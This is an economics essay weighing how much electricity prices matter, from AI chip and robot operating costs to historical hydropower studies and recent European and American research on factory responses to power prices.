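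theCUBE Research also compares countries. At published tariffs for mid-sized users, powering one GB200 rack at full load costs about $116,000 a year in Finland and $397,000 in Ireland, a gap it considers large enough to make a viable business unviable. Adding Epoch AI's figures for all other costs, about $1.04 million a year for a rack of this size, makes the Irish rack roughly 24 percent more expensive to own. That is a serious handicap, and a larger one than the 7 percent figure would lead one to expect. But *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a new 100-megawatt site with Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month. On that basis, the extra $281,000 is about one month's revenue from the rack, so the Irish business would be less profitable but still viable. Large users in Ireland also pay less than the published tariff, as theCUBE Research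 concedes.

Electricity's small share of the cost can still matter when a company compares two countries, because chips cost about the same everywhere and don't affect the comparison. McKinsey models a 100-megawatt data centre whose tenants bring their own chips and servers, and finds that electricity prices and cooling needs explain the cost differences between countries. Electricity can therefore decide between two sites that are otherwise equal. But leaving out the chips doesn't make the saving any larger, and a company will ignore a 5 percent saving if the cheaper site has some other drawback worth 10 percent. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who include the chips, estimate that doubling the electricity price would cost an American site $441 million over its life, out of a total value of about $10 billion.

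These calculations depend on the electricity price including everything the user pays for power. Supply-chain companies complain that most cost models count the electricity used but leave out the cost of generating plants and grid infrastructure, according to *Power grids can't keep pace with AI data center boom* (Huang, 2026). This omission matters little for a customer on a full industrial tariff, which already includes those costs. A company that builds its own power plant pays little for fuel but must also invest heavily in the plant. theCUBE Research estimates that on-site generation adds 5 to 17 percent to the cost of building an AI data centre.

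Companies that sell tokens are in a weaker position than those that own chips. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) describes how token prices plunged in 2026 while chip rents rose. This squeezes sellers' margins, so even a few percent of cost matters to them. But a seller that doesn't own its data centres pays the market rent for chips, and while chips are scarce, their owner keeps the benefit of cheap power.

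### An hour of robot work

A large industrial arm that welds car bodies, such as Fanuc's R-2000iC, draws about 2.5 kilowatts on average. If it costs $150,000 with its tools, safety fence and programming, and runs for 60,000 hours over ten years, the equipment costs $2.50 an hour. The electricity costs 12.5 cents or 50 cents an hour, depending on the country. Maintenance would add to the total and make electricity an even smaller share of it.

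Humanoid robots use less power. Tesla said in 2022 that its Optimus prototype drew about 500 watts when walking briskly, which is perhaps 0.6 kilowatts from the socket after charging losses. Tesla's target price for the robot has been $20,000 to $30,000. No one yet knows how long such a machine will last in daily factory work. If it costs $30,000 and lasts 15,000 hours, the machine itself costs $2.00 an hour, and electricity adds 3 cents an hour at the low electricity price or 12 cents at the high one.

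| Machine | Draw, kW | Other costs per hour | Power at 5 cents | Power at 20 cents | Rise in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chip | 1.1 | $1.30 | $0.055 | $0.22 | 12% |
| Blackwell chip, full load | 2.2 | $1.66 | $0.11 | $0.44 | 19% |
| Welding robot | 2.5 | $2.50 | $0.125 | $0.50 | 14% |
| Humanoid robot | 0.6 | $2.00 | $0.03 | $0.12 | 4% |

The Blackwell row uses Epoch AI's costs, and at the average load in that model the rise would be about 13 percent. So a fourfold difference in power prices, which is wider than most gaps between rich countries, changes the hourly cost of these machines by between 4 and 19 percent.

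A humanoid also needs computing. If it kept a whole H100 busy in a data centre, the chip would draw almost twice as much power as the robot's body and cost more to rent than the body costs to own. Most robots carry smaller chips, so this is an upper bound, but computing may well use more electricity than the body does.

The price of electricity hardly affects the decision to replace a worker with a robot. Paying 20 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 5 costs the owner of a welding robot an extra 38 cents an hour, while a factory worker in Germany or the United States costs over $40 an hour. Electricity prices would matter more if factories everywhere used the same robots, because wage differences would then stop mattering. Electricity would also make up a larger share of costs if the machines became much cheaper.

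### When a small share is a bad guide

Economists have a formal reason for judging an input's importance by its share of spending. Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that if productivity in one industry changes slightly, total output changes by that percentage multiplied by the industry's sales as a share of GDP. The same reasoning applies to a small change in the supply of an input:

percentage change in GDP ≈ (spending on the input ÷ GDP) × percentage change in its supply

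Hulten's theorem holds however complicated the network of suppliers and customers is, as long as markets are efficient. Firms buy electricity until another kilowatt-hour is worth only what it costs, so the price measures what the economy would lose without the last kilowatt-hour. In 2025, Americans paid an average of about 13.5 cents per kilowatt-hour and spent roughly $550 billion on electricity, or 1.8 percent of GDP. By the theorem, losing 10 percent of the supply would reduce GDP by about 0.2 percent.

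The same formula gives absurd results when applied to a large loss of electricity. It implies that halving the supply would reduce GDP by little more than 1 percent. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, mocked this reasoning in a 2013 speech, pointing out that without electricity there wouldn't be much of an economy. The formula fails because the least valuable uses of electricity are cut first, while deeper cuts would stop lifts, pumps and computers.

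David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi worked out the correction in a 2019 paper, *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*. They proved that the next term in the calculation depends on how an input's share of spending changes as the input becomes scarcer. If users can easily switch to a substitute, the share stays the same or falls, and Hulten's formula remains a good guide. If they can't, they bid up the price, the share rises, and each further loss does more damage than the last. When Baqaee and Farhi applied the correction to the oil shocks of the 1970s, it almost tripled the estimated loss of world output.

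A simple model shows how much the effect of electricity on output depends on users' ability to replace it with other inputs. Suppose an economy produces output from electricity and all other inputs, with electricity starting at 1.8 percent of spending. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which users cut electricity relative to other inputs when its relative price rises by 1 percent. In a standard production function that holds this elasticity constant, output changes as follows.

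| Change in electricity supply | Hulten's formula | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% lost | −0.2% | −0.2% | −0.3% |
| 20% lost | −0.4% | −0.4% | −1.2% |
| 30% lost | −0.6% | −0.8% | −3.9% |
| 50% lost | −1.2% | −1.8% | −23% |
| Supply doubles | +1.2% | +0.9% | +0.2% |

If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, electricity's small share of spending is a decent guide to the effect of even a large loss of electricity. If it is 0.1, the share is a very poor guide, because a 20 percent loss raises the price about eightfold and electricity's share of all spending from 1.8 to 12 percent. The elasticity is surely close to 0.1 over a few days, since a factory can't redesign its machines in a week, but it is higher over several years.

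Germany's loss of Russian gas in 2022 is a useful check on the more pessimistic estimates. In March, Baqaee and other economists used these methods to estimate that a sudden cutoff would cost Germany between 0.5 and 3 percent of GDP, while industry leaders predicted much worse. The flow had stopped almost completely by September. Germany's economy was weak in 2023 but did not collapse, partly because the country had some months to prepare and could buy gas elsewhere.

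The last row of the table suggests that abundant power alone does not make a country rich. If a country doubles its electricity supply without getting more machines, the extra power is nearly worthless because it has nothing to run. The same inflexibility is what makes a shortage so damaging. Countries that are short of power therefore have far more to gain from additional supply than countries that already have enough.

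### Expensive power and missing power

An H100 uses 1.1 kilowatt-hours an hour and loses $2.95 in rent for every hour it sits idle for lack of electricity. Its owner could therefore pay up to about $2.70 per kilowatt-hour, 32 times the American industrial price, before it made sense to switch the chip off. An aluminium smelter that sells metal at $2,600 a tonne and spends $1,400 a tonne on everything except electricity can pay at most 8.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. High power prices would close the smelter long before the data centre, but a shortage costs the data centre far more for each missing kilowatt-hour.

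Reliability matters to factories too, including some with small electricity bills. When a winter storm cut power in Texas in February 2021, Samsung's chip plant in Austin shut down and needed more than a month to return to normal. The company put the loss at 300 to 400 billion won, around $300 million. In a smelter, a few hours without power can let the metal solidify in the cells, and repairs may take months.

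Short interruptions cost little if the user can plan for them. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the American grid could free 76 gigawatts for data centres if they cut their annual consumption by 0.25 percent, at the hours of highest demand. For an H100, that is equivalent to 22 hours offline a year, or $65 in lost rent. At 8.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, the chip's electricity costs about $800 a year, so the interruptions would cost its owner about as much as an 8 percent increase in the power price. By contrast, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a site loses more from waiting a year for a connection than it would if its electricity price doubled.

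The owner of the idle chips often can't get power by outbidding the smelter, because grid operators don't ration scarce power by price alone. Texas, for example, now requires users of 75 megawatts or more that connect after 2025 to have equipment that lets the grid operator disconnect them in an emergency, however much they would pay to stay on.

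## Did cheap power make places rich in the past?

Rich countries use far more electricity per person than poor ones, and arguments for cheap power often start from this fact. The Swiss business federation economiesuisse, in *The time for energy policy self-discovery has run out* (2026), states that "Energy creates prosperity" and cites the correlation between the two as support. The correlation is strong, but it doesn't show how much of the prosperity came from the electricity. The best evidence on how much did comes from regions that got power early or cheaply because of their rivers.

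### Why a chart of energy and income can't show cause

Rich countries use more electricity than poor ones, but that doesn't show that electricity made them rich. Higher incomes may instead lead people to buy more electricity, which economists call reverse causation. If people bought 10 percent more electricity whenever their incomes rose by 10 percent, and electricity had no effect on income, a chart of the world's countries would look the same as if electricity had caused all the growth. Other things can also produce this pattern, since a country with honest courts and plenty of savings will probably be better both at getting rich and at building power plants.

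These charts also plot how much electricity people use, not its price. A chart of income against price would be much messier, because Germany and Britain are rich but have expensive power.

Whether electricity use or GDP rose first doesn't settle which caused the other. Many economists have tested whether changes in electricity use help to predict later changes in GDP, or the other way round. In James Payne's 2010 survey of this work, about 31 percent of the results for individual countries showed no link in either direction, 28 percent showed income predicting electricity use, 23 percent showed the reverse, and 18 percent showed each predicting the other. Even a clear pattern would be weak evidence of cause, because a utility that expects a boom builds power plants before it arrives, so electricity use can rise first even though the expected growth was the cause.

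A better test needs places that got cheap power for reasons unrelated to their economic prospects. Places with steep rivers come close, but rivers also carried goods and drove mills long before they generated electricity. The more careful studies therefore compare places with similar rivers, or different industries in the same place.

### Access, reliability and price

How a new dam can help a nearby business depends on the electricity supply the business had before. A business that had no electricity gains access to a new technology. One whose supply failed every week gains reliability, so it can run the machines it already owns for more hours. One whose supply was already good gains only a lower price, which matters little if its electricity bill is small.

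Historical studies often measure a mixture of the three, and most of the large effects they find come from places where electricity was new. When business leaders in rich countries ask for cheap power, they usually mean a lower price on a supply that already works. A data centre developer facing a three-year wait for a grid connection has a problem closer to one of access, even in a country where every house has electricity.

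Access doesn't guarantee growth either. Villages in sub-Saharan Africa often connect few customers and use little power after the lines arrive, which is why Masselus, Ankel-Peters and colleagues followed up a large grid extension in rural Rwanda in *10 Years After* (2024). In Kenya, Kenneth Lee, Edward Miguel and Catherine Wolfram offered randomly chosen rural households subsidised connections and found no meaningful economic gains in the following years (*Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification*, 2020). People who can't afford a fridge or a sewing machine have little use for electricity beyond lighting and charging phones. These results concern poor villages with few businesses, so they are weak evidence of what a new supply would do for a town with factories.

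### American dams before and after long-distance lines

In the first half of the twentieth century, hydropower was the cheapest electricity in the United States, but mainly for customers near a dam. Severnini (2014), in *The Power of Hydroelectric Dams*, compared counties with and without large hydroelectric dams from 1900 to 2000. All 154 counties had the potential for at least 100 megawatts of hydropower. For each county with a dam, he constructed a "synthetic control", a weighted average of undammed counties chosen to match its geography and its population before the dam. He treated any gap that opened between the two after the dam's completion as the dam's effect.

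Dams completed before 1950 raised population density by 51 percent after 30 years and by 120 percent after 50. Dams completed after 1950 had no statistically significant effect, and the published version of the study, Severnini (2023), describes their effects on growth as modest. In 1947 manufacturers in counties with early dams paid about 45 percent less for electricity than those in comparable counties, but by 2000 the difference was about 10 percent, too small to distinguish from chance.

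Severnini gives two reasons why the advantage faded. Coal and gas plants became much more efficient, so places without a suitable river could have cheap power too. Utilities also built high-voltage lines. The United States had very few lines of 230 kilovolts or more before 1950, but over 60,000 circuit miles of them by the end of the 1960s.

A new transmission line can shrink the discount that factories near a dam get on electricity, even if the dam costs the same to run. Suppose a dam sells power to nearby factories for 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, while a distant city pays 6 cents. If a new line can carry the power there for 1 cent, the dam's owner can earn 5 cents by selling to the city and has no reason to accept 2 cents from the factories. The line makes the dam more valuable to its owner, but the factories' price rises to 5 cents and their advantage over the city shrinks from 4 cents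 to 1.

The local discount lasts if the transmission line is too small to carry much of the power away, or if the government holds the price down. After the Bonneville Dam opened on the Columbia River in 1938, the federal agency that sold its power charged only enough to cover costs, about 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, and kept this rate for 28 years. Distance can also preserve the discount. Iceland has no power cable to another country, so in this respect it is more like an American county in 1930 than one in 2000.

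Counties with early dams kept growing after their price advantage had faded. Severnini attributes about half of the 50-year effect to agglomeration, the benefit that firms and workers get from being near one another. In Vancouver, Washington, for example, the aluminium company Alcoa began production in 1940 using Bonneville's power, and a shipyard and a paper mill also brought jobs. Much of the heavy industry later left, but the city came to rely on technology and services instead. A temporary discount can therefore have a lasting effect if it arrives while firms in an industry are choosing where to locate.

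That is the most encouraging result in this literature for advocates of cheap power, but some of the county histories make it hard to know how much of the growth the dams caused. In Anderson County, Tennessee, population density rose 223 percent relative to its synthetic control from the completion of Norris Dam in the 1930s to 1950. During those years the US government built the city of Oak Ridge there to enrich uranium for the atomic bomb. It chose the site partly for its electricity, but few places can expect such a customer. Travis County, Texas, which grew by 191 percent relative to its control after 1950, includes Austin, which has a state government and a large university. In Blount County, Tennessee, Severnini's main example, Alcoa built the dam itself to supply its smelter there.

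Other counties did badly. Fayette County, West Virginia, gained 16 percent by 1950 and then lost 36 percent. The average effect is unlikely to be due to chance, since it was larger than the effect in any of the fifty trials in which Severnini assigned imaginary dams at random. But those trials can't rule out that early dams were built in places with better prospects.

Population density is also an odd measure of wealth. It shows that people and jobs moved to these counties, which makes them competitive in the narrow sense, but their residents may not have been paid any more than people elsewhere.

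### The Tennessee Valley

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), created by Congress in 1933, was the most ambitious American attempt to develop a poor region with cheap power. *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push* (Kline and Moretti, 2013) compares the TVA's 163 counties with similar counties across the United States, in the South alone, and in six regions where Congress considered creating similar authorities but never did. The last comparison is useful because those regions missed out largely because of political infighting in Washington.

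Manufacturing employment in the TVA counties grew by 5.3 to 6.3 percentage points more per decade between 1940 and 2000, depending on the comparison. It grew fastest when federal spending was high, but the extra growth was still more than 3 points per decade after 1960, when the subsidies had largely stopped. Farm employment also rose during the subsidies but then fell back. Manufacturing wages hardly responded. Family incomes probably rose, though, because many people left farms for better-paid factory work.

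Kline and Moretti also estimated the effect on the whole country, using a model in which workers can move. The TVA's investments raised national manufacturing productivity by about 0.3 percent and produced benefits of $23.8 billion at a cost of $17.3 billion. But the valley's additional gains from factories clustering there came with equal losses in the places where the workers would otherwise have gone. A government that attracts factories from abroad can ignore such losses, since they fall on other countries. Subsidising power to move an industry would then achieve much less for the world as a whole than for the host country.

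The TVA also built a 650-mile shipping canal, a large road network, schools and flood defences, so Kline and Moretti can't say how much of the growth came from electricity. Kitchens (2014), in *The Role of Publicly Provided Electricity in Economic Development*, tried to isolate electricity's effect and concluded that the TVA had little impact on growth in the South between 1929 and 1955. He attributed this to the TVA's institutional history and the contracts it signed to expand its territory. According to Kline and Moretti and to Severnini, his earlier work found that households with TVA power paid about as much as households elsewhere. Large industrial customers got discounts of 3 to 34 percent, but TVA contracts had only a limited effect on manufacturers' value added.

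Kitchens's study comes closest of the historical studies here to testing the effect of a lower price alone, because many of the places he compared could already buy electricity from private companies. But he compared counties near TVA dams with others in the same state and year, so his results would miss a benefit that reached all of Tennessee. The TVA argued in 1965 that its low rates had pushed down prices in surrounding areas. If so, his comparison counties also had cheaper power, and the effect of cheap power was larger than he found.

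The two studies can both be right. The TVA may have industrialised the valley mainly through roads, the canal and construction spending, or through electricity that helped the whole region. Neither explanation supports the popular view that low electricity prices alone attracted the factories.

### Why early electric factories gained so little

In an 1890s factory, a steam engine usually turned a long iron shaft near the ceiling, and leather belts carried its motion down to the machines. Owners placed the machines according to how much power each needed and spread them over several floors to keep the shafts short. When a belt system needed repair, every machine on it stopped. Many of the first owners to electrify replaced the engine with one large motor and left the shafts and belts in place. They saved some fuel, but the factory worked much as before.

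The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in lighter, single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Paul David, an economic historian, described this change in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by then. Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882, but American manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s. Factory owners had been reluctant to scrap buildings that still worked, and few engineers yet knew how to design the new ones. David linked about half of the 1920s acceleration in productivity growth to the growing use of electric motors.

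On this account, two factories with the same electricity at the same price could get very different results, depending on whether their owners had redesigned the work. A country with cheap power but few people able to redesign the work would gain little from it at first.

Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, dispute that the delay was long. They studied 142 industries in 134 urban areas of the United States between 1890 and 1940. They compared industries that had always needed a lot of mechanical power, such as flour milling, with industries that needed little. If electricity raised productivity, the industries that needed more power should have pulled ahead in productivity faster in cities near a hydropower plant than in cities far from one.

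Cheap power did make places richer, and the difference had appeared by 1900. By 1920, being within 70 kilometres of a hydropower plant had raised productivity by about 10 percent in a power-hungry industry (75th percentile of power use) relative to one with modest needs (25th percentile). Firms in the affected industries also reorganised within about ten years, with more capital per worker, a wider variety of occupations, fewer craftsmen and more low-skilled workers.

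Fiszbein and colleagues also reproduced the delay that David described. When they ignored location and compared only industries across the country, the gains took decades to appear. They concluded that electricity brought gains quickly where it was cheap, and that most of the country had to wait for cheap power. Even in 1947, manufacturers more than 70 kilometres from an early hydropower plant paid about 1 cent more per kilowatt-hour, which was half the average price.

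This is good evidence that cheap power sped up the adoption of a new technology. It is weaker evidence about the total gain, because the method measures only differences between industries and so misses any benefit that all of a city's industries shared. Some firms also gained more than their workers did. Labour's share of income fell at first. Employment rose where firms had been small at the start, but where they had been large, productivity grew without new jobs.

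Data on individual plants suggest that electrification helped the factories that adopted it. In *Gains from Factory Electrification*, Damron (2025) studied manufacturers in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926, during a longer period when electricity's share of American factory power rose from 10 to 80 percent. Plants that electrified increased their productivity and output relative to plants that did not, and the effects on workers were mixed. Better-run companies may have electrified sooner, in which case the comparison would overstate electricity's effect.

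David's argument still holds in a milder form. Electricity raised productivity when firms reorganised around it, and the American evidence suggests that firms with a strong enough reason to reorganise could do so within a decade.

### Norway and Switzerland

Norway built its first hydropower industry in remote places. Electricity could not yet be sent far, and Oslo received its first line from another region only in 1922, so companies that wanted cheap power had to go to the waterfalls. Norsk Hydro, for example, built a fertiliser works and a whole town at Rjukan, in a narrow mountain valley. Leknes and Modalsli's *Who Benefited from Industrialization?* examines more than 140 plants built between 1891 and 1920, most of them in rural municipalities, and compares those municipalities with others that lacked suitable rivers.

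Municipalities with hydropower moved out of farming faster, and their people were more likely to change occupation. An earlier version of the study, published by Statistics Norway, found that high-skilled and low-skilled manual jobs increased at the expense of jobs in between. The comparison is fairly reliable because the location of waterfalls determined where companies could build. But it covers only three decades in which access to electricity and a low price arrived together, so it can't show how a low price would have affected a place that already had electricity.

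Switzerland began using electricity commercially in 1879, and its growth then accelerated compared with that of other industrialising countries, according to *Why is Switzerland so rich?*, economist Björn Brey's summary of his study for the Economic History Society. Much else changed in Switzerland at the time, so the acceleration alone is weak evidence that electricity caused it. In the full study, *The Long-run Gains from the Early Adoption of Electricity*, Brey (2021) therefore compared areas within the country, using their potential for waterpower to predict which would adopt electricity early.

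Areas that adopted electricity early developed faster and stayed ahead. In the published version, *Sparking Knowledge*, Brey looked for the reason and found that these areas had become better educated and more inventive. He found no evidence that they stayed ahead by continuing to use more electricity, accumulating more machinery or attracting more people, though these may still have played a part. The result doesn't fit well with economiesuisse's claim that energy creates prosperity, because the lasting advantage in Switzerland seems to have come from what people learned when electricity was new.

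Brey and Severnini disagree about why the early gains lasted. The American counties Severnini studied kept attracting people, but Brey finds no such effect in Switzerland. If the gains last because of clustering, a government today might start the process by subsidising almost any large power user. But if they last because of learning, subsidising a smelter or a data centre with few local engineers may bring little lasting benefit.

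### What unreliable power costs

Cheap electricity is of limited use to a factory if the supply is unreliable. In *How Do Electricity Shortages Affect Industry?* (2016), Hunt Allcott, Allan Collard-Wexler and Stephen O'Connell studied Indian manufacturers over the period 1992 to 2010. States with the worst shortages tend to have other problems too, so comparing them with other states would exaggerate the damage from shortages. The economists instead used yearly changes in the water available to hydropower plants, which affect shortages but are outside factories' control.

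India's average level of electricity shortages reduced the average plant's revenue by an estimated 5 to 10 percent. Productivity fell by much less, because a plant that stops for an afternoon can keep its cotton or steel for the next day. It mainly loses the use of its machines and of any workers it must pay anyway.

The cost of outages depends heavily on whether a plant has its own generator. Suppose the grid fails 7 percent of the time, electricity makes up 5 percent of a plant's costs, and generator power costs twice as much as grid power. Running the generator during outages then adds only 0.35 percent to total costs, not counting the price of the generator. A plant without one can lose up to 7 percent of its output while still paying rent and salaries.

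Large generators are cheaper per kilowatt, so buying one is more likely to be worthwhile for a large plant. In simulations by Allcott and his colleagues, shortages harmed plants without generators the most and distorted the size distribution of Indian industry. The study probably understates the long-run harm, because year-to-year variation doesn't capture the factories that nobody built after decades of bad supply.

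Chinese firms coped with power shortages differently, by buying more of the materials they had previously made themselves rather than generating more of their own power. In *Electricity Shortages and Firm Productivity* (2015), Karen Fisher-Vanden, Erin Mansur and Qiong Wang studied large industrial firms from 1999 to 2004, when China's power plants could not keep up with demand. They found that buying these materials let firms keep producing but raised their unit costs by about 8 percent. For a firm that spends 5 percent of its costs on electricity, the price of power would have to rise by 160 percent to raise unit costs as much. China still became the world's largest manufacturer within a few years of these shortages, which it ended by building power plants quickly.

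## What happens to existing factories when electricity gets dearer?

The historical studies could rarely separate the effect of low prices from the effect of access to power. Factories in rich countries already have a supply, so price changes there come much closer to showing the effect of price alone. Before closing a factory, an owner facing dearer electricity can save power, generate some on site, buy in the parts that take the most electricity to make, raise prices or accept a lower profit.

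### Why a plain correlation misleads

In national data for 28 European countries from 2008 to 2021, employment was 1 to 1.5 percent lower when electricity was 10 percent more expensive, according to Handelskammaren's *Electricity Prices and Employment* (2025), a chamber of commerce report. The link was particularly clear in manufacturing, transport and retail. The retail result is a reason to doubt the estimate, because service businesses spend so little on electricity that a 10 percent price rise should hardly affect how many people they employ.

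Something else may have moved both electricity prices and employment. A rise in gas prices makes electricity dearer, but it also raises heating bills and leaves customers with less to spend. An economic boom raises electricity prices and employment together, which can hide the harm done by dearer electricity.

A fall in output can also raise the average price a factory pays for electricity. Suppose a plant pays €500,000 a year in fixed grid charges plus 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If it uses 10 million kilowatt-hours, its average price is 15 cents. If it loses orders and uses only 8 million, the average rises to 16.25 cents. A researcher would see an 8 percent rise in price and a 20 percent fall in output, and might wrongly conclude that the higher price caused the fall.

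Better studies therefore use price changes that are unrelated to how well a plant's business is doing. Two good sources of such changes in Germany are a levy with a sharp threshold and grid charges that a regulator controls.

### Plants on either side of a threshold

Electricity users in Germany once paid a levy to support renewable power. The levy was 2.05 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010, or 17 percent of the average industrial price, and 3.53 cents in 2011, or 25 percent. A manufacturing plant could avoid nearly all of the levy if it had used more than 10 gigawatt-hours (10 million kilowatt-hours) two years earlier and its firm's electricity costs exceeded 15 percent of value added.

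*Do Electricity Prices Matter?* (Gerster, 2017) compares plants that used just over 10 gigawatt-hours of electricity with plants that used just under. A plant that used 10.1 in 2008 is probably much like one that used 9.9, except that it could get the exemption in 2010. The comparison would fail if better-run plants had deliberately used extra power to qualify. But the financial crisis made it hard for plants to aim for a particular level of use in 2008 and 2009, and Gerster found no suspicious cluster just above the threshold in those years, though one appeared in 2010, once the crisis had eased.

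Only about 18 percent of plants just above the threshold had an exemption, because the others failed the second test or didn't apply. Gerster therefore divided the jump in each outcome at the threshold by the jump in the share of exempt plants. If average electricity use jumps by 0.7 gigawatt-hours and 18 percent of plants caused the whole increase, those plants must have used about 4 gigawatt-hours more each.

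That is roughly what he found. Exempt plants used 3.9 gigawatt-hours more electricity, and electricity's share of their energy use rose by 21 percentage points as it replaced mostly oil and gas. He found no short-run effect on output, exports or jobs.

But the 90 percent confidence intervals were very wide, running from a loss of €34 million to a gain of €47 million for output, and from a loss of 59 to a gain of 78 for jobs. The average plant using between 1 and 10 gigawatt-hours had sales of about €30 million and 78 employees in 2013. So Gerster's result is consistent with the exemption having no effect or doubling the size of a plant.

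Gerster and Lamp (2024), in *Energy Tax Exemptions and Industrial Production*, improved on this by studying a later reform. From 2013, plants needed to use only 1 gigawatt-hour to qualify for an exemption, and the number of exempt manufacturing plants rose from 683 to 1,663. They matched 351 newly exempt plants with similar plants that still paid the full levy, now 5.28 cents, and compared how each group changed between 2011 and 2013.

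The exemption cut the price of an extra kilowatt-hour by 31 percent, and the plants used about 3 percent more electricity. Sales rose by 0.8 percent and employment by 0.7 percent relative to the matched plants, but neither effect was statistically distinguishable from zero. Given the standard errors, the true effect on sales was probably between −2 and +4 percent, a much narrower range than the threshold comparison gave.

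This range rules out a large gain in competitiveness, but it still includes a gain in proportion to what plants saved. The average newly exempt plant saved about €200,000 a year, or 0.7 percent of its sales. If output rises by 2 percent for each 1 percent fall in cost, the exemption should have raised output by 1.4 percent, which is well inside the range.

Gerster and Lamp followed the same plants until 2017. The plants' extra electricity use grew to nearly 8 percent, partly because the levy rose. The plants also invested significantly more from 2014 to 2016, so some benefits may take longer to appear, but Gerster and Lamp still found no clear effect on sales or employment.

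Many managers didn't think the exemption was worth applying for. Only about 35 percent of eligible plants just above the old threshold claimed it, although it would have saved a plant of that size around €180,000 in 2010. Applicants had to pay for accountants and for an assessment of how they could save energy. Managers would presumably have paid for these if they had thought the levy threatened their plants.

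The exemption also encouraged waste. In their own version of the threshold comparison, Gerster and Lamp found that exempt plants used about a third more electricity in 2010 and 2011. A price cut of around a fifth is far too small to explain that increase. Under the old rules, a plant that used less than 10 gigawatt-hours lost its exemption two years later, so using extra power to stay above the threshold could save it money. Gerster and Lamp's simulations suggest that this incentive could raise a plant's use by up to 27 percent.

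### One more cent in grid charges

*Do Manufacturing Plants Respond to Exogenous Changes in Electricity Prices?* (von Graevenitz and Rottner, 2022) uses local grid charges to study more than 7,000 German plants from 2009 to 2017. Germany has between 800 and 900 local grid operators, and a factory can't choose among them. The national regulator limits each operator's revenue, and operators publish their charges each October for the following year, so a factory can't negotiate its charge, and a change in its orders can't affect the charge for the same year. The study compares each plant with itself as its charge changed, after accounting for industry-wide changes each year.

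When the charge rose by 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, plants bought 3.3 percent less electricity. A cent was 5 to 7 percent of the average price, so the price elasticity of demand was between −0.4 and −0.6. Revenue, hours worked and capital did not decline significantly.

Much of the response to higher prices came from plants that generated their own power. For each one-cent rise in price, they bought 9.5 percent less electricity from the grid, while other plants bought 1.9 percent less. Their total electricity use hardly fell, and those with fossil-fuel generators burned about 11 percent more fuel. Power made on site was largely free of taxes, levies and grid charges, and its share of German manufacturers' electricity use rose from 17 percent in 2009 to about 25 percent in 2017. This helped the plants more than it helped Germany, because the cost of the grid was spread over fewer kilowatt-hours.

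It is not surprising that an increase of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour led to no job losses. The median plant in the sample used 1.35 million kilowatt-hours in 2016, so the increase would cost it €13,500 a year. For the median workforce of 110, that is about €120 per worker, less than an ordinary annual pay rise. The study shows that a typical German factory can absorb a small increase in the price of power, and it covers many small plants that earlier research had ignored. It provides little evidence about how a doubling of the price would affect factories, or how a smelter would cope with higher prices. Von Graevenitz and Rottner warn that a crisis in which gas and electricity both become more expensive could do severe damage, because generating power on site would no longer be a cheap alternative.

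### The studies that find job losses

*The interplay between green policy, electricity prices, financial constraints and jobs* (Bijnens, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2021) covers over 200,000 manufacturing firms in Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Britain from 2009 to 2017. It estimates that a 20 percent rise in electricity prices would cut employment by 2 to 4 percent in the most affected industries, such as chemicals, metals and paper. *How enduring high energy prices could affect jobs* (Bijnens, Hutchinson and Saint Guilhem, 2025), written for the European Central Bank, estimates that a permanent 10 percent rise would cut employment in energy-intensive sectors by up to 2 percent.

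If electricity makes up 5 percent of a factory's costs, these numbers imply that employment falls by 2 to 4 percent for each 1 percent rise in total cost, which is plausible for metals and chemicals that buyers can easily get from abroad.

The 2021 study puts the total at about 150,000 jobs for a rise of this size, but it counts workers who move to another firm or region as well as those who lose work. Firms with poor access to credit cut more jobs than others. Some firms may therefore cut jobs because they run short of cash while prices are high, which a loan could prevent, rather than because they are no longer viable.

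Gas prices can easily distort estimates of how electricity prices affect whole industries. In *The impact of electricity prices on European manufacturing jobs*, Bijnens, Konings and Vanormelingen used data for 24 manufacturing sectors in 14 countries from 2008 to 2016. At first, dearer electricity seemed to reduce employment about as much in sectors that use little electricity as in those that use the most, which makes no sense if electricity is the cause. When they added gas prices, diesel prices and coal use, the effect disappeared except in metals, paper, refining and chemicals. In those sectors, the employment elasticity was about −0.05. It was −0.13 in the six most industrialised countries, but that estimate is based on only 138 observations.

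These are effects within a year or so. The model includes the previous year's employment because employers take time to adjust. Under its assumptions, the long-run elasticity is about −0.06 for all 14 countries and −0.36 for the six. The gap between these estimates suggests that the long-run effect is poorly understood.

French firms reacted more strongly than the size of their energy bills would suggest. Fontagné, Martin and Orefice (2023), in *The Many Channels of Firm's Adjustment to Energy Shocks*, examined price rises that hit individual manufacturers between 1996 and 2019. The firms became more efficient, moved energy use between their plants and imported more of their materials. They also passed the whole extra cost on to foreign customers, which protected their profit on each item but reduced their sales. Their production, exports and employment still fell. Marin and Vona (2021) also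 found harm to individual French plants, but according to Bijnens and colleagues, firms offset some of it by moving jobs to their other plants.

Some American states provide a milder test because they require utilities to get a minimum share of their power from renewable sources. *The U.S. Manufacturing Sector's Response to Higher Electricity Prices* (Wolverton, Shadbegian and Gray, 2022) compares similar plants in states with and without such rules between 1992 and 2015. Plants under the rules paid electricity prices about 2 percent higher and used 1.2 percent less electricity, or 1.8 percent less if they were energy-intensive. This implies an elasticity of −0.6, close to the German one. Output and employment also fell, but by less than electricity use.

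A 2 percent rise in the price of power adds about 0.02 percent to the average American manufacturer's costs. If output fell by even a few tenths of a percent, the price increase can hardly explain the whole drop. States that adopted renewable energy rules may have differed from other states in ways that matching didn't capture.

In another null result, CERE's *New paper on the effects of energy price shocks* reports that energy price shocks generally had no significant effect on Swedish manufacturers' demand for labour from 2004 to 2022. Their demand for electricity responded little even over five years, so responses do not always grow with time.

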